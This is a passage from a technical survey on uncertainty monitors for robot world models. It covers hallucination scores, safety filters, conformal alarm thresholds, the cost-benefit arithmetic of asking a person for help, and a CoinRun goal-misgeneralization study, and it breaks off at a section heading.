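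Some of the spread may come from randomness in the world and not from epistemic uncertainty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two. Each of their K predictors returns a probability distribution pₖ for the next latent state, and the score is

u = H(average of the pₖ) − average of H(pₖ),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the predictors return the same wide distribution, the outcome is random but they agree about it, and u is zero. If each returns a narrow distribution in a different place, the average is much wider than any one of them, and u is large. For five equally wide distributions that don't overlap, it is ln 5, or about 1.6.

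A second signal needs only one model. Many world models generate a prediction from random noise, so developers can run the same model several times on the same plan and measure how much the results vary. This requires no extra training, but the model must make a new prediction for each sample. The signal also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that has correctly learned that a coin can land either way will give varied predictions, even though it has nothing more to learn about the coin.

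The monitor can also measure how far a state is from the training data, for example by finding the nearest stored example or by checking how well an autoencoder reproduces the state. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, usually badly when the input is unfamiliar. Running the autoencoder takes one pass through a small network, whereas a nearest-neighbour search has to store the training data and look through them. Both methods measure unfamiliarity rather than error, and a simulator may generalise well to new situations or be wrong about common ones.

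A monitor's accuracy also depends on whether it checks the state alone or the state and action together. Seo and colleagues tested density estimates, which score how common an input is in the training data, on a simulated car whose unsafe region was absent from those data. A score based on the state and action together correctly classified 87% of the cases in one of the two classes, safe or unsafe, compared with 56% for a score based on the state alone.

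All of these scores are better at detecting situations with little data than at detecting hidden changes in the world. They can stay low on a wet floor that looks dry to the cart's sensors, because the aisle and the braking are both familiar.

### Three kinds of hallucination

The most detailed test of such signals in a large world model is by Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but no longer matches what the environment does. Their model encodes an image as a latent state, predicts the next latent state from the action, and decodes the result into an image. They distinguish three failures:

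- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the present scene wrong. An unfamiliar maze may come out with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To find it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between examples and check whether the prediction error rises by at least 10%.
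- In scene-diverging hallucination, the prediction contains an impossible event several steps ahead, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The second kind is especially bad for a planner, because if the simulator predicts nearly the same future for a hard stop and a gentle stop, the planner has little basis for ranking one above the other.

Hansen and Wang propose three scores, which need neither labels nor extra training. The round-trip residual is

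u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖,

where ẑ is the predicted latent state. If ẑ describes a scene that the encoder and decoder can't represent properly, turning it into an image and back changes it.

The model produces ẑ by starting from noise and removing it in several steps. After each step k, it has an estimate x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ of the finished result. Flow instability, u_f, is the average size of x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̂⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ over the second half of the steps. A high u_f means the history and action do little to determine the result. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes these estimates anyway.

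Inter-seed variance, u_s, is the variance of ẑ over N predictions made with the same history and action but different random noise. It is an example of sample disagreement and takes the most computation of the three.

All three scores rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. To correct for this, Hansen and Wang divide each one by m, the root-mean-square change in the latent state from one step to the next:

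u_norm = u / m.

They trained a model with 350 million parameters, largely following the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 of the 210 simulated control tasks in MMBench2, their 427-hour video collection. They then tested the scores on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from those 200 tasks. To measure the real error, they compared the predicted images with the true ones and calculated how much better the model did than a forecast that repeats the last frame. All three corrected scores had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this gain, so the model's advantage tended to be smaller where the scores were higher.

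That is a strong correlation, but the correction for motion may account for much of it. Hansen and Wang also measured how well each score picks out cases where the model ignores actions and cases where it does no better than repeating the last frame, which they call divergent. The AUCs were:

| Score | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
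| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

For divergent scenes, motion alone does about as well as the three scores. This is probably because the trivial forecast, which repeats the last frame, is almost perfect when little moves, so the model rarely beats it. A small m also makes the corrected score large, so the score and the label correlate even if the score contains no information about the model's knowledge. The scores outperform motion more clearly for ignored actions, by 0.065 to 0.084.

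The AUCs are also aggregated by task, so they seem to measure how well the scores identify tasks the model handles badly. A monitor on a cart would need to identify which of the cart's next few plans is unsafe.

### Is hallucination a matter of coverage?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a data-coverage problem, and their best evidence comes from changing the training data. Sampling it evenly by task, instead of by frame, gave more weight to tasks with short recordings and improved the predicted images by 0.88 decibels. Before any training on the 10 unseen tasks, the model's predictions for them were about 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After training on 50 recorded trajectories per task, chosen by a planner that sought out high round-trip residuals, the predictions were 3 decibels better than repeating the last frame. The normalised score for planning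 with the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 when the data came from expert policies or human play.

Other results fit the claim less well. The number of training frames for a task predicts either failure barely better than guessing. It is a crude measure of coverage, since a swinging pendulum needs fewer frames than a large maze. Distance to the nearest training examples is a better measure, but it was still less accurate than the three corrected scores. Hansen and Wang also trained on 50 trajectories of random actions from each unseen task. The images improved almost as much as with the chosen data, but the planning score fell to 0.228, below its level without any data from those tasks. They ran only three episodes per task, so the drop may be noise. Coverage may also help a planner mainly when it includes the kinds of action the planner would consider.

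Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a different cause, wrong labels in the released data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates, and CEM exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. More data with the same error would not have fixed the problem, since further training on the original labels brought success to only 42% on a subset of 50 problems. Training on corrected labels brought it to 82% on the full set.

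Gaps in data coverage therefore explain many hallucinations, and it makes sense to collect more data where the scores are high. But Hansen and Wang varied only the data and kept the labels and the rules of familiar tasks fixed, so their experiments can't show how many real failures have other causes.

### Checking the states in a plan

A planner can use a novelty score during its search and not just after it. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), Jing and Boularias add an autoencoder to DINO-WM and train it on the same images as the world model. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts a series of latent states, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild each of them. The plan's total cost is

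L = L_g + w · Σ L_r(zᵢ),

where L_g is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, L_r(zᵢ) is the rebuilding error for the i-th predicted state, and w is a weight. CEM then looks for a plan with a low total cost.

Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets, of between 100 and 1,000 trajectories, in three simulated tasks with a robot arm. The final distance from the goal fell by 7% for pushing small particles (from 0.391 to 0.362), 27% for a rope (from 1.394 to 1.014) and 42% for a cloth (from 9.228 to 5.372). However, they averaged only five scenes per task and reported the best of four weights for each. Some of the gain may be luck, because results varied erratically with the weight. For the cloth, the distance was 5.372 at w = 0.25, 8.246 at 0.375 and 6.109 at 0.5. Too much weight can also make the planner neglect the goal.

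The method examines predicted states, which may look familiar because the prediction is wrong. More scenes would not remove this weakness. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the world model for a simulated car had never been trained on a drive into a certain unsafe region. When a plan took the car there, the model predicted that the car would jump straight back to a safe and familiar place, where a check on the state alone would find nothing unusual.

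Tian and colleagues found the same with plans from a long search. On problems that CEM had solved at some point, they tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that failed from those that still worked. Distance to the nearest training example had an AUC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The best of several other novelty scores, including Jing and Boularias's, reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The planner chose all these plans because they appeared to end at the goal, so their predicted endings looked much alike.

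Their own remedy compares the planned actions with the predicted states. DINO-WM predicts one state for every block of five actions. A small network g estimates from two successive predicted states what the actions in between must have added up to, and the planner pays a penalty for any discrepancy:

r = (1/H) · Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where H is the number of blocks and s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in block t. On Wall, this raised CEM's success from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and across the tasks where they timed it, it added at most 3.1% to planning time. Penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success only to 61%, perhaps because they shared the same faulty labels. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) had already concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

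The round-trip check brought no significant gain for planners whose search rarely went wrong without it, and in one case success dropped from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend first running a planner on about 50 problems and executing its plan after every round, to find out whether it needs the check.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) instead checks whether a predicted state could follow from the present one. It takes real pairs of successive latent states, adds random noise to the second, and trains a network to estimate the direction back towards the clean state. The network receives zₜ₊₁ + σε, where ε is the noise and σ its scale, and learns to return −ε/σ. At run time the network receives the world model's prediction in place of the noisy state, and the score is the squared length of its output. A higher score means the prediction would have to move further to look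 like a possible next state.

Training MEND requires no labels of right and wrong predictions, but putting its score on a fixed scale requires some predictions known to be correct. It was trained on about 500 trajectories, and one check takes about half as much computation as one prediction by the world model. On Wall its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for a simple density estimate that fits one bell curve to valid states. On PointMaze, a maze task, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. MEND also estimates which parts of the image are wrong, which could help a person judge the prediction. It can also correct those parts, but a single correction reduced the error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze.

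For these AUCs, Alrasheed and colleagues labeled predictions with above-median error as wrong, so half counted as wrong by definition. The test shows that MEND can rank large errors above small ones, which is easier than finding the errors that would change a decision. MEND also misses wrong predictions that describe valid states. If the simulator predicts that the cart will stop 16 cm short of the rack, the predicted scene is possible, but the braking would not produce it.

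Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch such cases by inferring the action from the predicted states, much as Tian and colleagues do, but the AUC was 0.49, about chance. The two results may be compatible, because MEND was tested on recorded trajectories, whose actions are ordinary, while a long search on Wall produces actions too large for the movement the model predicts. Alrasheed and colleagues have not tested MEND in a working controller.

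### Safety filters that use uncertainty

A safety filter sits between the planner and the machine and replaces actions that it rates as unsafe. Seo and colleagues built one, called UNISafe, from the ensemble score u. It works as follows:

1. The developers choose a threshold ε for u, using normal trajectories that they kept out of training.
2. The filter treats any predicted state with u above ε as a failure, just like a collision or a toppled block.
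3. A second network learns, entirely inside the world model, how close the robot will come to failure from each state if it acts as safely as it can. The same training produces a fallback policy.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action. If the robot could still avoid failure from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which picks a threshold by ranking past cases. With 99 normal trajectories and a tolerance of 5%, they would summarise each trajectory by a high value of u, sort the values, and take the 95th smallest. If future normal trajectories come from the same source, at least 95% of them should stay below this threshold for nearly all their steps. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee any level of recall.

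In tests of the UNISafe filter, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe filtered 38% of the actions and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the simpler filter. A version that used the plain spread of the ensemble's predictions reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished. UNISafe left fewer unfinished because it separates lack of knowledge from randomness.

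*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds UNISafe's uncertainty to its own safety margin, because a safety policy trained inside a world model can exploit the model's errors just as a planner can. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses residuals instead of an ensemble. Its filter builds a set of plausible errors from the differences between earlier predicted latent states and those inferred from observations, then evaluates the next action under the worst case in that set. Like any residual-based monitor, it becomes more cautious only after a first error.

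### Steering and reporting

Most of these methods steer the agent away from plans that the simulator may have got wrong, but do not alert a person. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, a person operated a real robot arm to remove blocks from a Jenga tower, and UNISafe overrode the person's movements when it rated them as too uncertain, instead of asking the person for advice.

Steering is also easier than reporting a problem, because the score only has to rank the candidate plans for one situation. A monitor that reports problems has to compare one plan with a fixed threshold, so its score must mean the same thing in different situations. This is why the round-trip check of Tian and colleagues can nearly double a planner's success rate even though they found no score that reliably identifies an individual bad plan.

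Steering fails when there is no good alternative. If every route to the rack requires a kind of stop that the simulator has never learned, a planner with a novelty penalty will choose the least unfamiliar route and carry on. Seo and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in UNISafe, which assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. They therefore call for a separate monitor to detect when the whole system's confidence has dropped.

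Steering also keeps the agent away from the data that would improve its simulator. Hansen and Wang use the same kind of score for the opposite purpose, sending the agent towards high values to collect data. This is reasonable in a simulation but could be dangerous in a warehouse with people in it.

A system could combine the two by steering first and reporting only if the best remaining plan still scores above the threshold. The cart would take the slow, familiar approach to the rack when there was one and ask a person only when there wasn't. This would reduce needless questions, but the plans the monitor had to judge would already have been selected for good predictions. In tests by Tian and colleagues on Wall and Cube, the best AUC for telling bad plans of this kind from good ones was 0.63.

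## When should an alarm become a question to a person?

A monitor produces a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which the agent interrupts a person. They usually have many records of normal operation and few of real mismatches, so they often set the threshold from the normal records alone. This limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Whether an alarm justifies a question also depends on how common mismatches are, how much harm they do, and whether help can arrive in time.

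### Setting a threshold from normal runs

UNISafe uses conformal calibration. In the simplest form of this method, developers take the highest score from each of n normal runs and rank these scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated false alarm rate α, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In the earlier example, with 99 runs and a 5% rate, the threshold is the 95th score, since 100 × 0.95 = 95.

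If the next run is normal and comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability is 5%. This holds for any score and any world model, however poor.

The 5% applies to a whole run, so it is much stricter than a false alarm rate of 5% per step. It is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developers might have collected. The set they have could easily give a true rate of 3% or 7%. Smaller sets are even less reliable. With seven runs, the lowest false alarm rate that can be guaranteed is one in eight normal runs, and there is a 13% chance that the true rate is above 25%. A guarantee of 5% needs at least 19 runs.

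### A cable robot and a gauge reader

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes two monitors that set their thresholds this way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, built for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it from more than 7,000 miles away. The monitor uses a world model that learned only from normal runs and predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state. The monitor's score is the average width of that distribution.

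Ward and colleagues had 14 normal runs and nine failures, mostly dropped cables, for calibration and testing. They split the normal runs in half 32 times, using seven to set a threshold with α = 15% and seven to test it. On average, the monitor passed 87.9% of the normal runs and flagged 95.1% of the failures. The 87.9% pass rate agrees with the guarantee, but a test this small could hardly have contradicted it, because the uncertainty is 17 percentage points and a single run out of seven changes the pass rate by 14 points.

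The guarantee also assumes that later normal runs resemble the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues list several things that can break this assumption, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and a change in how the operator works. Even a new background colour might raise false alarms. In one run, the score rose each time the robot tried to grab a cable and gave up. These attempts were harmless but rare in the training data.

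The other monitor is for a four-legged robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trained one world model on videos of good readings and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each model has its own threshold, and the system treats a video that scores above both as out-of-distribution. In the tests, the out-of-distribution videos had glare, shadow or blur. The table gives results for a score based on the error in predicting the latent state. The first column shows the share of calibration videos that score below each threshold.

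| Threshold level | Out-of-distribution videos flagged | Good readings recognised | Known failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 76% | 89% |
| 100% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

At the 100% level, the threshold equals the highest score in the calibration set, so one odd video can make it too high from then on. Raising a threshold normally reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. Here it also made good readings harder to recognise, because a good reading has to score low on one model and high on the other.

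Ho and colleagues recommend the 90% level for its balance. But they write in one place that avoiding false alarms matters more for safe deployment, and in another that false alarms are preferable to misses. Calibration can't settle which error is worse, because it doesn't account for the consequences of either.

### Why the guarantee says nothing about recall

Calibration uses only normal runs, so its guarantee covers only normal runs. A monitor that used no data from the robot and raised an alarm at random on 5% of runs would meet the 5% false-alarm guarantee but would catch only 5% of mismatches.

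Real scores also differ widely. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks how objects in a scene interact and uses a conformal threshold set from successful demonstrations. The paper measures detection by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. After calibration, the monitor scored 0.68 and 0.64, while the strongest alternative scored 0.22 and 0.33.

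More normal data would make the false alarm rate more predictable, but developers need examples of mismatches to estimate recall, and that estimate holds only for mismatches like the examples.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 steps, 10 of which contain a real mismatch. If it has 90% recall and a 2.5% false alarm rate per step, it raises 9 true alarms and about 250 false ones, so only about 3.5% of its alarms are real.

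In general, if a share b of steps contain a mismatch, R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

When b is 0.1%, perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 3.5% to 3.8%. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.09%.

The same monitor can therefore seem reliable in a test with many failures and unreliable in ordinary use. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a simulated robot arm, changing the arm's starting position and moving the objects so that the arm failed more often. The arm failed in 27.4% of 3,000 trials. The monitor raised an alarm in 94% of the trials that would have failed and 16% of those that would have succeeded, so about 69% of its alarms were correct. In the standard version of the tasks, the arm fails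 only 2% of the time, so if the monitor's two alarm rates stayed the same, about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

### When a question is worth its cost

An alarm that is real only 3.5% of the time may still justify a question. Let p be the probability that going ahead will cause harm, H the size of that harm, e the share of it that advice would prevent on average, and c the cost of the question, including the wait. Going ahead has an expected cost of pH. Asking costs c and leaves p(1 − e)H, the harm that advice fails to prevent. So the agent should ask if

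c + p(1 − e)H < pH, which simplifies to p > c / (eH).

Suppose asking a question is as bad as 1 unit of harm, the harm at risk is 200 units, and advice prevents it 80% of the time. The agent should then ask whenever p is above 1/160, or about 0.6%. If every real mismatch would cause harm, p is 3.5% after an alarm, so asking prevents 5.6 units of harm on average, which outweighs the 1 unit for asking.

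Over the 10,000 steps, never asking leads to a total loss of 2,000, asking at every alarm to 819, and asking at every step to 10,400. The 819 consists of 259 from the questions, 360 from the cases where advice fails, and 200 from the mismatch that the monitor misses.

The absence of an alarm is also useful. If the harm were 2,000, asking would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded 0.06%. Without a monitor, p is 0.1% at every step, so the agent would have to ask every time. When a monitor raises no alarm, p falls to about 0.01%, and the agent can go ahead without asking.

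The rule depends on the probability of harm given an alarm, whereas conformal calibration limits the probability of an alarm given a normal run. To calculate the first from the second, developers must also estimate the recall, how common mismatches are, and how often a mismatch does harm. If they have enough cases, they can estimate p at different scores and set the threshold where p reaches c/(eH). This threshold might be quite different from the one set by a conventional false alarm rate of 5%.

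The cost of a question also depends on how many the cart asks. A cart that computes ten scores a second would get through 10,000 steps in 17 minutes and raise an alarm about every four seconds. No adviser could answer them all, so the cart would have to combine alarms that probably share a cause into one question. Experience with driverless cars shows that backlogs raise c and wrong answers lower e.

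### Stopping, slowing, replanning and updating

Suppose the cart can also slow down, which carries a penalty of 0.3 but prevents 60% of the harm. With the original harm of 200, slowing down is better than going ahead once p is above 0.25%. Asking becomes the best choice only once p is above 1.75%, compared with 0.6% when the cart can't slow down. The cart can also ask while moving slowly, which gives the adviser more time.

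Stopping is a good response if the machine can stop safely and stay safe afterward. An aircraft or a walking robot in mid-stride cannot do this, because it needs constant control. A car that stops in a fast lane or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. If a robot is holding a pan over a flame, the pan keeps heating after the robot stops. Stopping can also depend on what the simulator has wrong, as on the wet floor. In these cases, developers need a fallback that keeps some control, such as circling, leaving the road or putting down the load.

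Replanning is faster than asking, but it usually relies on the same simulator. It works best when the simulator is still accurate but the plan has failed, as when an object slips and the robot has to pick it up again. Crosby and colleagues had a planner search a world model for a short correction after each alarm, then return control to the arm's usual policy. One planning cycle on a real robot took 108 milliseconds. In the 3,000 simulated trials, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The corrections prevented 369 failures but caused 102.

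Based on these totals, replanning would do more harm than good if the arm failed in fewer than about 9% of trials and the rates of rescue and damage stayed the same. Those rates may change, because on a task where the arm already succeeded 98% of the time, the monitor raised an alarm in only 5 of 300 trials and the corrections produced one extra success. Success fell only on the task of putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, where the world model predicted grasps that didn't happen and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over.

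Crosby and colleagues also ran 50 trials in which a real robot had to open a lunchbox. All 16 trials without an alarm succeeded. Of the 34 with an alarm, 14 succeeded and 20 failed despite replanning. An alarm went off in every failed trial, so a better detector would not have helped, but asking a person might have. A robot could replan first and ask only if the alarm continues.

Updating the simulator can prevent the next mistake but usually comes too late for the present one, and it can also introduce errors. Wang, Cheng and colleagues warn that a world model updated from its own errors may forget rare events and absorb the biases of the current policy. They propose checking the update on the failure that prompted it and on a fixed set of other cases. An update also changes the monitor's normal scores, so developers have to recalibrate the threshold. In their survey of world-model safety,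 Wang and colleagues therefore treat the simulator, the planner and the monitor's thresholds as parts of a single version of the system.

Sometimes the agent only needs a better look. When a gauge is distant and blurry, the gauge reader zooms in and checks again. After a known failure, it records the gauge and returns to it after visiting the others. Hodge and colleagues recommend that, when developers deploy the system, they define the response to alerts, including the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause.

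### How long can help still work?

An answer is useful only if the detection delay, the wait for a reply and the time needed to act on it add up to less than the time left. If an adviser takes 10 seconds to reply, the cart travels 20 m in that time at 2 m/s, so it would have to ask more than 20 m before the rack. At 0.5 m/s, about 5 m is enough.

A monitor that detects problems early in recorded videos can still be slow on a real robot. The gauge reader's monitor recognised out-of-distribution cases in recordings about two seconds before a human observer did, but on the real robot one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the data had to travel to a remote computer. A delay that long may be acceptable for reading a gauge but not for stopping a cart.

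*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the time limit directly. Its simulated household robot uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The VLA model commits to 50 actions at a time, or five seconds of movement, without processing new images. A separate world model predicts what the cameras should show as the robot carries out these actions. If the predictions and the images differ for long enough, a monitor raises an alarm and the VLA model rewrites the remaining actions.

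In the paper's illustration, an object slips at step 15 and the alarm comes at step 20. The new actions start at step 23 because the VLA model needs three steps to produce them. Without the monitor, the robot would carry on until step 50.

To find out when repair becomes impossible, Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot during 12 multi-stage tasks and tried a fixed set of repairs. They counted an alarm as timely only if the new actions could start before the last point when any of these repairs still worked. The table compares monitors that all had a false alarm rate of about 5% per run. Timely recall is the share of disturbances with a timely alarm.

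| Monitor | Timely recall | Disturbed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| World model that uses the planned actions | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Best score from the VLA model itself | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| World model without the actions | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 37.9% | 31.0% |

Monitors with nearly the same false alarm rate differed by a factor of two in timely recall. Even a timely alarm often failed to save the run. When Liu and colleagues replayed runs from the first alarm, the best repair method had a rescue rate of 16.9% and spoiled 2.8% of runs, while waiting for the next batch of actions had a rescue rate of 7.4% and spoiled 4.8%.

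Liu and colleagues tested repair delays of up to one second, much less time than a person needs to understand a scene and reply. A person could help only if the robot first did something safe that kept the repair possible.

### Does acting on the alarm change the outcome?

In *RESCUE* (October 2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues examined more closely what can still be done at each moment of a run. They recorded 1,562 runs of two VLA models on simulated tabletop tasks, and 262 of the runs failed. During each run they saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted runs from 10,083 of these states, several times each, for 128,340 restarts in all. In some restarts the robot continued as before, and in others it first followed a recovery script, in which it froze, sometimes lowered its arm and let go of the object, and then drew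 back.

A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. In the main test of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state recoverable by continuing. Adding the recovery script raised this to 34. The last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script, in runs that lasted 220 steps. So the time left to recover depends on the help available as well as on the robot's situation.

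The script could also make things worse. In a test that added random noise to the robot's movements, 51 of 87 failed runs contained a state from which the robot could recover by continuing, but only 41 contained one from which it could recover with the script. In 8 of 20 failures that the researchers sampled more heavily, the script's chance of success fell and later rose again.

One monitor in the study raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress. In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, it flagged 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133. Many of these alarms came too late for recovery, partly because recovery became impossible so early that even randomly timed alarms were late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

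### Good detection, useless alarms

An alarm that is too late to rescue a run can still save time if the robot stops and starts again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this with never intervening. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. Let f be the share of otherwise successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. Stopping is worthwhile only if f is below

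f* = [p / (1 − p)] × S / L.

Here p is the share of runs that fail, S is the average time saved per failed run, counting undetected failures as zero, and L is the time a false alarm adds.

For the progress monitor, p is 13.7%. A correct alarm saves about 87 steps, worth 0.09, and the monitor flags 88% of failures, so S is about 0.08. A false alarm causes an unnecessary reset and another attempt, so L is about 1.24. These values give a limit of 1.0% on the false alarm rate. The actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen the threshold to give 5%, and acting on the alarms added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task. Even for a perfect detector that flagged every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3%.

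About two thirds of this monitor's alarms were correct, but they were not worth acting on. For stop-and-reset to be worthwhile in the robot study, about 93% of alarms would have had to be correct. In the earlier cart example, asking about alarms was clearly worthwhile even though only 3.5% of them were real. The two cases differ in how much it helps to act on a correct alarm and how much it hurts to act on a false one.

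Ordinary measures of detection don't show whether acting on an alarm saves anything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged their monitors by five measures of detection or timing, including three versions of AUC, and the monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons. But stopping and resetting showed no reliable saving over never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Sending the same alarms to the recovery script cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no reliable saving in the two main tests. Alarms did produce savings in some tests where failures were more common, including one where 34% of runs failed.

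Part of the problem was that a score could get a high AUC just by tracking how long a run lasted. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, while successful runs ended earlier, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUC of 1.000 but gave no warning of failure. When the researchers compared scores only from the early part of each task, the progress monitor's AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

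Adding detection time to the measure doesn't solve this either. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates a robot's progress from a VLA model's internal activity. The paper defines the goal as minimizing the false alarm rate plus λ times the average detection time, where λ sets the importance of speed. But the average includes only failures that the monitor detects, so a monitor that immediately catches one failure in ten scores better than one that catches all ten slightly later with the same false alarm rate. The formula also leaves out whether anyone can do something useful after the alarm.

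The robot study is limited because all its failures were harmless timeouts in simulation and no person gave advice. If each correct alarm had also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset, the progress monitor's alarms would have done as much good as harm. Asking a person might also be less disruptive than a reset, because after a false alarm the adviser could tell the robot to carry on from where it paused.

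## Does asking for help improve results in experiments?

Several research groups have tested agents that hand control to an expert when a monitor raises an alarm. Help from a more capable expert usually improves an agent's results even if the agent asks at the wrong moments, so doing better than an agent that never asks is weak evidence that the monitor works. A fairer test compares the monitored agent with one that asks equally often but at random.

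Suppose a robot succeeds in 50% of its runs, and an expert would succeed in 90% of them. If the robot hands a quarter of its runs to the expert at random, the overall success rate is 60%. If a perfect monitor picks the same number of runs from those that would have failed, the rate is 72.5%. In this example, a monitor improves on random selection only if the overall rate is above 60%.

### Running past the coin

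*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels. The agent had learned to run right, so it jumped over the coin and carried on to the wall. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned a goal that matched the real one only during training.

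The expert was a second agent trained on the test levels. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the action for that one step. Trinh and colleagues ran the game on 1,000 levels and compared triggers with the agent asking for help on the same share of steps. They did not limit or penalize requests.

Five triggers used the probabilities the agent's policy gave to its possible actions. They made the agent ask for help when the highest probability was low, when the probability of the chosen action was low, when the raw score behind either probability was low, or when the probabilities were spread widely. Each threshold was a percentile of the scores from the training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on about 20% of steps in the test levels too, so moving the coin had hardly changed the agent's overall confidence.

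All five triggers performed about equally well, and each did better than never asking, even when requests were rare. But the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that maps normal inputs close to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from it. One took the game image as input and did barely better than the five confidence triggers. The other took the activity of the policy's second-to-last layer and did clearly better. However, asking at random beat all five confidence triggers and roughly matched the Deep SVDD triggers.

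Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because many of them come early. If the agent takes 20 steps to approach the coin and asks for help on a random 10% of steps, it has an 88% chance of getting advice at least once before it passes the coin, whereas an agent that asks only at the wall gets no advice before that point.

### Why the agent stayed confident

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two triggers on the test levels, with the expert available. Developers can't normally do this, but it gives a benchmark. Both triggers did far better than the others, and the combined agents outscored the expert playing alone.

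The trigger that used game images sent help requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that used the policy's internal activity sent them on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to send them near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels were.

This suggests that the policy's internal activity does not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn the full reward by running right, so it had no need to detect the coin. If the network has no information about the coin, moving the coin can't change its action probabilities. The evidence is indirect because a trigger could also fail by not using information the network has.

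A policy can be overconfident in familiar situations as well. *REALM* (2025) presents a system that uses a policy's uncertainty to choose what kind of help to request from a person. Many of the system's misses occurred because the policy had settled on one way of acting even though its training data contained several.

### Nineteen environments and no consistent winner

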